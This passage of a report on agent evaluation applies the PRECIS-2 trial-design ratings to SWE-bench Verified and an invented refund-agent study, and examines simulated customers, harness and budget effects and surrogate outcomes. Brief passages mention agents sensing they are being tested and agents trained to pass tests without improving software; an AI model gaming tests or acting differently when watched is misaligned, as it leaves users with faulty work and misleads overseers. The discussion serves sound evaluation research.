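SWE-bench Verified and an invented field study show how the ratings work. For SWE-bench Verified, the intended user of the results is a software company deciding whether to hand its everyday coding work to an agent. Making that decision is a harder use of the results than comparing models.

In the field study, an online shop randomly assigns half of its refund requests to the agent and half to staff for eight weeks. The study excludes refunds above £200, which staff will always handle, and requests in foreign languages, which the agent would have to handle after launch. The vendor keeps an engineer on call throughout, which it doesn't do for its ordinary customers. Managers may edit the agent's instructions but can't change its model or tools. Shoppers can ask for a person at any time, and they receive a short survey two weeks after each refund request.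 The main outcome, taken from the shop's records, is whether the shopper got the right amount within 30 days without asking again.

The ratings below are this report's own, and they come from a single rater.

| Domain | SWE-bench Verified | Refund agent field study |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 1: screening removed more than two thirds of the tasks, including many with vague descriptions | 4: only the foreign-language requests are missing |
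| Recruitment | 1: the designers took old issues from project histories | 5: requests arrive as they always do |
| Setting | 1: the agent works on a copy of the code, and nobody depends on the result | 5 for this shop, 2 for other shops |
| Organisation | 2: evaluators supply a working harness and a prepared task, which a company would have to arrange itself | 3: ordinary staff run the agent, but with an engineer on call |
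| Flexibility of delivery | 2: evaluators can choose any harness, but nobody clarifies the task or redirects the agent during a run | 3: managers control the instructions but not the model or tools |
| Flexibility of adherence | Blank: there is no user | 5: customers can leave the agent whenever they like |
| Follow-up | Blank: nobody uses the patch, so there is nothing to follow | 4: one short survey in addition to normal records |
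| Primary outcome | 2: passing hidden tests matters to developers, but it doesn't mean they would accept the patch | 5: the customer gets the right money without having to chase it |
| Primary analysis | 5: all 500 tasks count, and a run that produces no patch is a failure | 5: every request counts in the group to which the shop assigned it |

The benchmark deserves its score of 5 for primary analysis. The score would be lower if an evaluator excluded the tasks on which the agent crashed or ran out of time.

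Leaving follow-up unscored is more debatable. On a literal reading of PRECIS-2, the benchmark would score another 5, because a study that never contacts its participants is as unobtrusive as possible. But a trial that doesn't contact patients can still check their hospital records later, while a patch that nobody merges leaves no later record to check. A 5 would therefore imply that the benchmark has unobtrusive follow-up, when it has none.

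The two scores for setting are also deliberate. The shop that ran the study can treat it as direct evidence about its own systems. The results may not carry over to a shop with different software and customers, just as results from a trial in a city clinic may not apply to a rural hospital.

### How far raters agree

*The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity* (Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues, 2017) reports the main test of PRECIS-2. In it, 19 experienced trialists each scored up to 15 trial protocols without discussing them. Agreement was good in seven of the nine domains, with intraclass correlations above 0.65. This correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between trials rather than disagreement between raters. The estimates for recruitment and adherence were much less certain, and raters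 wanted more information about both.

Scores in every domain had discriminant validity, meaning that they distinguished pragmatic trials from explanatory ones better than chance. However, the scores were compared with the overall judgement of two of the researchers, who had both helped develop PRECIS-2. The result therefore shows that people who did not develop the tool can use it to reach much the same judgements as those who did, but not that trials with high scores better predict what happens in ordinary care, which is the kind of prediction a buyer of agents would most like to have.

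The raters of the five American trials agreed much less, with intraclass correlations from 0.05 to 0.31, although they had trained together. Johnson and colleagues calculated the correlations for each trial rather than each domain, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2017 figures. But the raw scores also varied a good deal. For a trial of antiseptic bathing in hospitals, the adherence scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

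Raters don't always agree with their own earlier scores either. Lipman and colleagues asked the leaders of five trials to rate their own designs twice, about a year apart. Of the 45 pairs of ratings, 24 changed, but only three changed because the trial had. In ten cases the leader scored the same design differently, and the other eleven changes mostly came from confusion about what a domain covered. Several leaders had scored adherence for trials in which patients had nothing to adhere to.

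Later users report mixed experiences with scoring. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?* scored 54 trials of treatments for age-related muscle loss, and agreement between raters was good to excellent in eight domains but lower for setting. *How pragmatic are the randomised trials used in recommendations* assessed diabetes trials from the viewpoint of French general practice. Its raters settled many scores only after discussion and found some domains open to interpretation despite the published examples.

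PRECIS scores also depend on who does the rating. *The value of the pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary wheel* (Bratton, Nunn and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team behind a skin disease trial used the original PRECIS to settle an argument about whether their trial was pragmatic. On a scale from 0 to 100, one member scored eligibility at 0 and the others scored it between about 50 and 80. The statisticians had to guess at the domains about clinical expertise, and some of the clinicians struggled with the one about analysis. Bratton and colleagues point out that a trial's own team may have an interest in calling it pragmatic, and they recommend adding raters from the trial's independent committees.

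A vendor has at least as strong an interest in calling its evaluation realistic. A sensible panel for rating an agent evaluation would include someone who knows the ordinary work, someone who understands the harness, and at least one person with no commercial interest in the result. None of these tests involved agents, so raters may agree even less when scoring agent evaluations. In the table above, a one-point gap means little, but the four-point gap in recruitment would probably remain if someone else did the rating.

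### Why the scores should not be added up

Adding the nine scores into one total would hide differences between trials. Bratton and colleagues criticise an early scheme that summed the ten PRECIS scores and classed trials with up to 30 points as explanatory and those with more than 35 as pragmatic. Two trials in the same class could differ considerably. The cut-offs also vary between schemes. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* sets the limit for explanatory trials at 15 points and classes those with 16 to 35 as balanced, so a trial with 25 points is explanatory under one scheme and balanced under the other.

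A high score in one domain doesn't make up for a low score in another. SWE-bench Verified averages 2.0 over the seven scored domains, but only 1.5 without primary analysis. Counting every failed run is good practice, but it doesn't make the tasks any more like a company's own work. A buyer should look first at the domains where the evaluation differs most from the intended use, and ask whether those differences could change the result.

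Averages are more useful for describing a large group of trials. *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* (Saesen, Depreytere and colleagues, 2023) audited 42 trials of cancer treatments labelled "pragmatic". The median trial scored 3.13 per domain, barely on the pragmatic side of the midpoint, and individual trials ranged from 1.57 to 4.44. Eleven took place at a single centre, and 26 used a surrogate as their primary outcome. An earlier review of 28 lymphoma trials not selected for being pragmatic found a median of 3.5, though its raters skipped two domains.

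Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from the label, and many of the publications gave too little information to check it. Saesen and colleagues were unable to score one or more domains in 24 of the 42 trials. None of the trials that began after 2009 had published PRECIS scores to justify the label. The raters were not clinicians and had to look up what usual care involved, so individual scores may be off, but the gaps in the publications do not depend on the raters' judgement.

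When a report of an agent evaluation omits who chose the tasks, how much engineering went into the harness, or what happened to abandoned runs, raters should leave the affected criterion blank. Some raters of medical trials have instead given a 1 for missing information. Bratton and colleagues object that this makes a badly described trial look explanatory when it may not have been.

### Why a high score is not a better score

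Norton and colleagues stress that pragmatic trials are not inherently better than explanatory ones. In a young field, they expect more explanatory trials first, to find out how something works, and more pragmatic ones later. The same order makes sense for agents, since a shop would be reckless to give an untested agent access to its payment system just to score a 5 on the setting criterion.

Explanatory studies also make it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the refund agent does badly in the field, the cause could be the model, the instructions, a slow database or staff who override it. To find out, an engineer has to hold most of these constant and change one at a time. SWE-bench Verified's low PRECIS-2 scores make it less useful to a company deciding whether to use a coding agent, but many of the design choices behind those scores help a developer test whether a new version fixes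 bugs better than the last.

PRECIS-2 covers only applicability, meaning how readily people can use the results in the intended setting, and not whether the results are right. Eleven of the 42 cancer trials did not randomise patients, six of them because they had only one group, and no PRECIS-2 domain deals with that. A shop could run its agent on live requests, with no comparison group and no checks on the records, and the study could score highly even though its results would be unreliable.

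The tool is most useful when a team compares the scores with its own intentions. Darker, Loudon and colleagues (2022) did this in *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design*, after a pilot trial of a stop-smoking programme for women in disadvantaged parts of Ireland. They had wanted a pragmatic trial, but the seven team members judged the pilot more explanatory than pragmatic. Recruitment, for example, had relied on local advisory groups, tailored leaflets and personal approaches to doctors, well beyond what the health service normally does. The team planned to use the scores to decide whether and how to run a full trial. A shop could score its own pilot of an agent to see which of the vendor's extra efforts it would have to pay for if it went ahead.

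### What the nine domains leave out

PRECIS-2 assumes that one group in the trial receives usual care. A benchmark usually has no such group, and the PRECIS-2 wheel doesn't show that it is missing. A review of sarcopenia trials added a tenth domain for the control group, which would be useful for rating agent evaluations too. SWE-bench Verified would score 1 on this domain or be left blank. The refund study would score 5, because the half of its cases not given to the agent goes to the staff who do the work now.

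PRECIS-2 also doesn't account for version changes. It rates a study's design, and Lipman and colleagues concluded that trial designs are fairly stable from one year to the next. An agent's model may change several times in a year. If the vendor updates the model halfway through the refund study, flexibility of delivery might deserve a higher score, since ordinary customers get such updates too. But the result would be an average over two agents, one of which no longer exists.

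A more serious omission is that PRECIS-2 has no domain for harm. Its only outcome domain covers the primary outcome, so a study can score 5 on every domain without recording whether the agent exposed a customer's address or refunded the wrong person's card. The person harmed may not be a participant, as when the agent sends the refund for a gift to the recipient instead of the buyer.

Detecting rare harms requires a large number of requests as well as realistic conditions. If 1,000 requests pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 300 serious errors a year for a shop that handles 100,000 requests a year. A PRECIS-2 score does not depend on how many requests a study includes.

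Evaluation awareness doesn't fit any of the domains either. Patients generally know they are in a trial, and the follow-up domain partly allows for the effect of being watched. A database full of invented names, or a line in the instructions, may reveal to an agent that it is being tested. A realistic setting removes only some of these clues, and in the App Store study the researchers had told the agent that it was being tested.

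An evaluator could address these gaps without adding scores by printing three statements beside the wheel: which versions of the model and harness ran, and on what dates; which harms the evaluator looked for, and in how many requests; and what the agent could see that might have indicated it was being tested.

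## Tasks, users and working conditions

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are tidier than most programming work because they were selected for clarity and easy grading. Such selection can also make some kinds of work rare in a benchmark or exclude them entirely.

### How selection changes the mix

The Remote Labor Index shows how much benchmark designers may have to leave out even when they start from real jobs. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as jewellery designs, animated advertisements and floor plans. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that require somebody on site, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that graders can't easily inspect in a browser, such as back-end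 software. That left 43 categories, and the finished benchmark covers 23. Within the remaining categories, they excluded projects that depended on contact with the client.

The remaining projects are still much closer to paid work than most benchmark tasks. Most are samples of past jobs that experienced freelancers sold to the researchers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But each brief came from the person who had already finished the project, and the researchers asked for clarification where they needed it. An agent taking the benchmark is therefore given some information that the freelancer may have had to get from the client in the original job.

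Leaving out back-end work probably lowers the score, since agents are relatively good at software, but leaving out contact with clients probably raises it.

Designers can also make benchmark tasks more like real work. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks with short requests and workspaces full of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. The best of the 13 models completed about six tasks in ten. In about half of the failures, the agent left out information, and in 87% of those cases it had already found that information. A short request leaves the agent to guess how much detail the user wants, which a carefully specified task would state. However, ShellBench has no tidier version of the same tasks for comparison, so its scores don't show how many failures the short requests and cluttered workspaces caused.

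### Reweighting a benchmark score

The correction for a different mix of requests is a weighted average:

field success = Σ (share of the type in the field × success rate on the type)

The sum runs over all types of task. Suppose 80% of the requests in the refund agent's benchmark are routine and 20% are disputed, meaning the customer and the shop disagree about what happened. The agent gets 90% of the routine requests right and 50% of the disputed ones, so its score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82%. At the shop, 40% of requests are routine and 60% are disputed, perhaps because an older system already settles the easy ones. The formula predicts a score of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50, or 66%, for the shop.

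The shop then checks a large sample of the agent's decisions and finds that 55% are right. The mix of tasks accounts for 16 of the 27 points between the score and this result, and the other 11 come from something else.

The prediction rests on two assumptions. One is that every type of request in the field also occurs in the benchmark. If a tenth of the shop's requests are in languages that the benchmark doesn't include, the 66% applies only to the other nine tenths. Overall success could be anywhere from 59%, if the agent fails all of those requests, to 69%, if it gets them all right. The shop can narrow that range only by testing the agent on requests in those languages.

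The other assumption is that the success rate within a type is the same in the benchmark and in the field. "Disputed" is a broad label that might cover a late parcel with a clear tracking record in the benchmark, but a customer's word against a courier's at the shop. Dividing disputes into narrower types makes the assumption more plausible, but leaves fewer benchmark tasks for estimating each type's success rate.

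If the benchmark has 100 requests, only 20 are disputed, and most of the reweighted prediction depends on those 20. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 7 points for the original score and 13 for the reweighted one, so the observed 55%, which is 11 points below the prediction, could be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, the margin for the reweighted score falls to about 4 points, and the 11-point gap needs another explanation.

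The shop can estimate its own mix of tasks by sorting a few hundred past requests by hand. Developers who replay real traffic through a new model sample real tasks directly, so they don't have to guess how much weight to give each type.

### What people leave out

Some of the gap between benchmark and deployment scores may arise because customers don't write like benchmark designers. The most detailed evidence is about medical chat assistants, which answer questions but don't use tools, so it applies to agents only to the extent that they depend on what people tell them.

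In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to act on as though they were at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

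Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in at most 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

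The second loss came after the models answered, because participants were poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

These participants were acting out a script. Someone who actually had the headache could describe it first-hand, but might also be frightened. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for details a patient has left out. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether the people using them would also do better.

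### Dividing the gap into steps

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* reanalyses this study and divides the fall in success at naming conditions into three steps. Success is 95% with complete prompts written by doctors, 83% when patients put the case in their own words in a single message, 64% when they describe it over several turns, and 34% when people use the model and then give their own answer. A benchmark with patients' wording and longer conversations could have revealed the first two drops, 31 points in total, in advance. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which only a study with people can measure.

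The number of points attributed to each step depends on the order in which the analysts take the steps, because the causes overlap. Suppose they had moved to several turns first, while keeping the doctors' complete descriptions. The model would have had little left to ask about, so the longer conversation might have lowered success by only a few points, and patients' wording would have accounted for more of the drop. The two together would still have lowered success by 31 points, from 95% to 64%. But if people's choices had come first, even the division into 31 and 30 points could have changed.

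The split of the refund agent's gap between success rates and request mix also depends on which the shop changes first. Suppose the shop measures the agent's success rates on its own requests and finds 85% for routine ones and 35% for disputed ones. Those rates produce the observed 55% with the shop's mix and would produce 75% with the benchmark's. If the shop changes the rates first, they account for 7 points of the gap and the mix for 20. If it changes the mix first, the rates account for 11 and the mix for 16. The results differ because the agent's success rate fell most on disputed requests, which are also more common at the shop than in the benchmark. Neither order is more correct, so the shop should report both.

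Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, multiplies losses instead of adding them. In his example, an evaluation keeps 70% of the valid signal in its tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its grading, which leaves at most 42% overall. He presents this as a heuristic, which works only if the losses are independent. The losses in the refund example are not independent, so multiplying them would not remove the dependence on order.

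The last 30 points in the medical study are also a remainder, which includes anything that separated the trial from the earlier steps, just as the refund agent's 11 points include everything except the mix. The roughly equal division comes from one study of three old models, so it is not a rule for other systems. The final step applies to an agent that only advises staff, but not to one that pays refunds by itself, because no customer has to choose among its suggestions.

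### Simulated customers

Benchmarks for customer service agents usually have another model play the customer, because people are slow and expensive. τ-bench, one of the most widely used, works much like the refund benchmark, with tasks from retail and air travel. Two research groups have replaced the simulated customer with real people to see whether the agent's success rate stays the same.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first varied only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o was always the agent, and its success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across these models. They then chose 18 of the tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five runs with a simulated customer the agent had passed, from none to all five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks.

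The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. It averaged 50% with the simulated customer, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success. The averages are close only because larger errors at individual levels partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs. Across all levels, the success rates with simulated customers and with people differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

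Part of the error on the hardest tasks would probably have appeared even with a perfect simulator. A task that an agent solves one time in five has a 33% chance of looking impossible because the agent fails it five times in a row. Chance is harder to use as an explanation for the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks. The agent averaged above 60% over the whole benchmark, so chance alone would tend to raise a second measurement of those tasks. Each level had only three tasks, so neither figure is precise.

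The results also depended on who the customers were. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

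A shop could use customer groups as the types in the reweighting formula. It would need a success rate for each group, but a benchmark with one simulated customer provides only a single rate for all customers.

Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They judged the agent responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. Most of the failures with people began with the customer, who had misunderstood something or done only part of what the task required. An agent in a real shop still has to deal with such customers, so fixing only the errors that appear in simulation would not prevent many of these failures.

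*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with a newer agent, found a wider gap. In it, 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The simulators tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of the messages from people.

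More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Four models trained specially for this role produced success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' difficulty in following instructions. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

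Other flaws in the same benchmark make scores too low. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had caused the benchmark to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could pass a task five times out of five.

The medical study also included simulated patients, which were even less informative. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results on each scenario were unrelated to people's results, so the simulation couldn't show which scenarios people would find difficult.

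Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons between agents, followed by a smaller test with people that covers easy and hard tasks in each domain. This seems sensible, provided that evaluators check whether the agents rank in the same order when tested with people. If the refund agent earned its benchmark score with a simulated customer, a gap like the largest in their study, 14 points, would more than account for the missing 11. The shop could check this by having a few dozen people play the customer on the benchmark's own tasks. The results would still differ somewhat from those in deployment, because people acting out a script are not trying to get their own money back.

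### Budgets and harnesses

Even with the same tasks and customers, an agent's success rate depends on how long it may work and how much it may spend. Developers measure this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests of cybersecurity agents in which each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by a similar number of percentage points. A success rate for such an agent therefore applies only to the budget at which it was measured. When a time limit cuts runs short, a slightly more efficient agent can score much higher than an equally able but slower one.

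Whether a tight limit makes a score wrong depends on what the score is meant to measure. Stopping an agent early produces an underestimate of its capability. But if the evaluator wants to know how a model performs in a particular harness at a particular price, the limit is part of the test, and the result may be accurate for that combination but not for others.

The opposite problem arises when a benchmark allows more time and spending than a business would. Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index of nine tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and more than four minutes before its first output. A customer waiting in a chat window would have left by then, and many refunds are worth less than $26.54. A shop would have to run the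 model at a lower setting or use a cheaper model, and the leading score would not apply in either case.

A higher price doesn't always buy much more success. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5% at $1.01 per run, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at $0.17. A company that chose by score alone could pay nearly six times as much for about one more success per 100 tasks.

Some leaderboards now publish enough detail to compare agents' working conditions as well as their scores. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks agents on 122 professional tasks and lists the effort setting, harness, running time and output tokens beside each score. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of the tasks, but Opus took 177 hours in total and Kimi took 61. Each model ran in its own developer's harness, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model or the harness caused the difference in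 time.

Evidence on the size of harness effects is mixed. AlphaEval found a gap of 11 points between two harnesses running the same model, and Brand and Denain found a larger one on SWE-bench Verified. ShellBench found only small differences across five harnesses. Kirgis and colleagues list causes that may help explain why these results differ. Adding a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%, and instructions from the benchmark, the harness and the model's developer sometimes contradicted one another. Developers also train models to work with particular tools, which can make them worse in somebody else's harness.

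Well-developed harnesses with similar tools may therefore produce similar scores, while a harness that lacks something the task requires can lower the score greatly. A shop that connects an agent to its own payment system is more likely to have the second kind of harness. It can test this cheaply by running the benchmark tasks again in its own harness, with its usual spending limit and a payment system that sometimes times out. Any fall in the score would come from the working conditions, since the tasks and the simulated customer would be unchanged.

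### Help from people

Staff can also raise the share of correct refunds by taking over difficult cases. The shop's agent gets 35% of disputed requests right and 85% of the others. If it hands half of the disputed requests to staff, who get 90% of those right, the share of correct refunds rises from 55% to about 72%. The share would rise further if the agent could recognise the cases it was likely to get wrong and hand those over.

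That improvement depends on people having time to help. In this example, people still handle 30% of all requests, and the gain shrinks if they are too busy to review those requests properly. An evaluation in which an expert is available to answer every question therefore predicts performance in an understaffed shop as poorly as a benchmark with no human help.

### The Remote Labor Index as working conditions improved

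Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen from 2.5% to more than 40% in about a year, and part of that rise may come from better working conditions for the agents. For each project, three human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

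When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Many failures were basic, with nearly 18% of submissions containing corrupted, empty or unusable files and 36% incomplete. GPT-5 scored 1.7% in a command-line harness and 0.8% in one that operated a graphical desktop, a difference of only about two projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. These agents had newer models and better working conditions. They worked on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, could take up to 24 hours per project, and had a second agent that criticised their drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The rise since 2025 therefore reflects improvements in models, harnesses and budgets together.

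The latest scores are much higher still. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Any conclusion about freelance work based on the original 2.5% is badly out of date.

The budgets also affect what the scores mean to a client. In the mid-2026 tests, the spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, each acceptable one would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professional's work. The actual cost was probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that not too many runs would reach them. A client would also have to check the work to find the acceptable projects. In the original study, graders took about 11 minutes per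 project, and they had a professional's version to compare it with, which a client would not have.

Software can't yet do that checking reliably. When the Center tried an automated judge on GPT-5.5's projects, the judge accepted 17.9% of them, while human graders accepted 6.25%. The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, so its errors would matter more to a client deciding whether to use an agent than to a developer comparing two agents.

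The overall rate also averages different kinds of work. The early successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualisations, so a client who needs engineering drawings should reweight the results by category. Agents' success on this benchmark did not fall as human working time rose, so sorting projects by how long they take a person would not help. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that clients were combining skills in new ways, so the weights would need regular updating.

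## Choosing the outcome

An evaluation with realistic tasks, users and working conditions can still mislead if its grader measures the wrong outcome. The shop wants customers to get the right amount of money without having to follow up. A benchmark might instead record whether the final database matches an answer key, or whether a second model gave the conversation a passing grade. These are surrogate outcomes, easily measured results used in place of the one people care about.

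### Why a surrogate can mislead

Medical researchers rely heavily on surrogates. Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure prevents strokes, so the developer of a new drug can run a smaller, quicker trial by measuring blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 45% of new drugs on surrogate evidence between 2010 and 2012, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

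The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic warning about surrogate outcomes. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats with drugs seemed a sensible way to save lives. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned the 75% whose extra beats had been suppressed to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo. Treatment had therefore already worked in every patient who entered the comparison, if success meant suppressing extra beats.

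The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Extra heartbeats were a warning sign in untreated patients, but the drugs that removed them more than doubled the death rate. A benchmark score could fail in the same way. Programmers whose patches pass more tests may well write better software, but an agent trained to pass tests may find ways to pass them without improving the software.

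A surrogate that fails in one setting may still work in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later stretched the trial's result to heart conditions it hadn't covered. The FDA grades surrogates by the evidence behind them, as candidate, reasonably likely or validated. Validation usually requires clinical trials showing that the surrogate predicts the real benefit. Researchers rarely check agent benchmarks against results in the field, so most benchmark scores are at best candidate surrogates.

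### From passing tests to lasting benefit

Possible outcomes for an agent can be put in order of their distance from what users want.

| Outcome | Coding agent | Refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | The patch passes hidden tests | The database matches the answer key | Anything the test's author didn't think to check |
| Rubric grade | The patch meets written criteria for good code | The conversation meets written criteria for good service | Qualities that nobody wrote down |
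| Expert acceptance | A maintainer would merge the patch | An experienced colleague would approve the decision | Facts the expert can't see |
| Work used | The project merges the patch and keeps it | The shop lets the decision stand | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Lasting benefit | The software is better months later, by more than the cost of review, repairs and any harm | Customers get the right money, and the shop saves more than it loses on checking and mistakes | Little, but it is slow to measure and hard to credit to the agent |

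This order reflects how close each measure is to the goal, not how accurate it is, so a careful test can be a better guide than the judgment of an expert who lacks the relevant facts.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 coding tasks graded with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. The rubrics come from the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who decide which patches to merge into their project's code. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. The rest affect how high a passing patch scores. The criteria cover whether the code works, as well as tidiness, restraint and the quality of the agent's own tests.

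One task required a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was correct, but the patch failed a blocking requirement because a later change to the function would have split the message in two. Tests of the program's current behaviour would not have found this fault.

When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on a revised version, 54.6%, according to *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* by the tracker LLM Reference. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the public leaderboard now uses version 2.0. Cognition, which makes the benchmark, also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in what counts as good code.

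### What maintainers made of passing patches

SWE-bench Verified uses tests in place of a maintainer's judgement. To measure how far the two differ, the research organisation METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

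The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. The projects had originally merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. This seems fair, because maintainers reviewed 31 of the failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

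After the adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

METR treated the human baseline of 68% as exact, although it was measured on only 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's adjusted gap and the unadjusted gap of 34.9 points together imply that the adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the baseline were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. The gap is clearly real, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

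The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. All the rejected patches had passed the tests, but some didn't fix the reported problem and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality, which raised the test score a lot even though a maintainer would still have had to send them back.

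Some conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. In other ways the review was harder than usual or less realistic. The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally rely on and may have recognised some of the human patches, and the issues were old.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review. METR also expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24 points shouldn't be applied to the agents of late 2026.

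The study also does not establish whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best of their time, and it reversed in scikit-learn.

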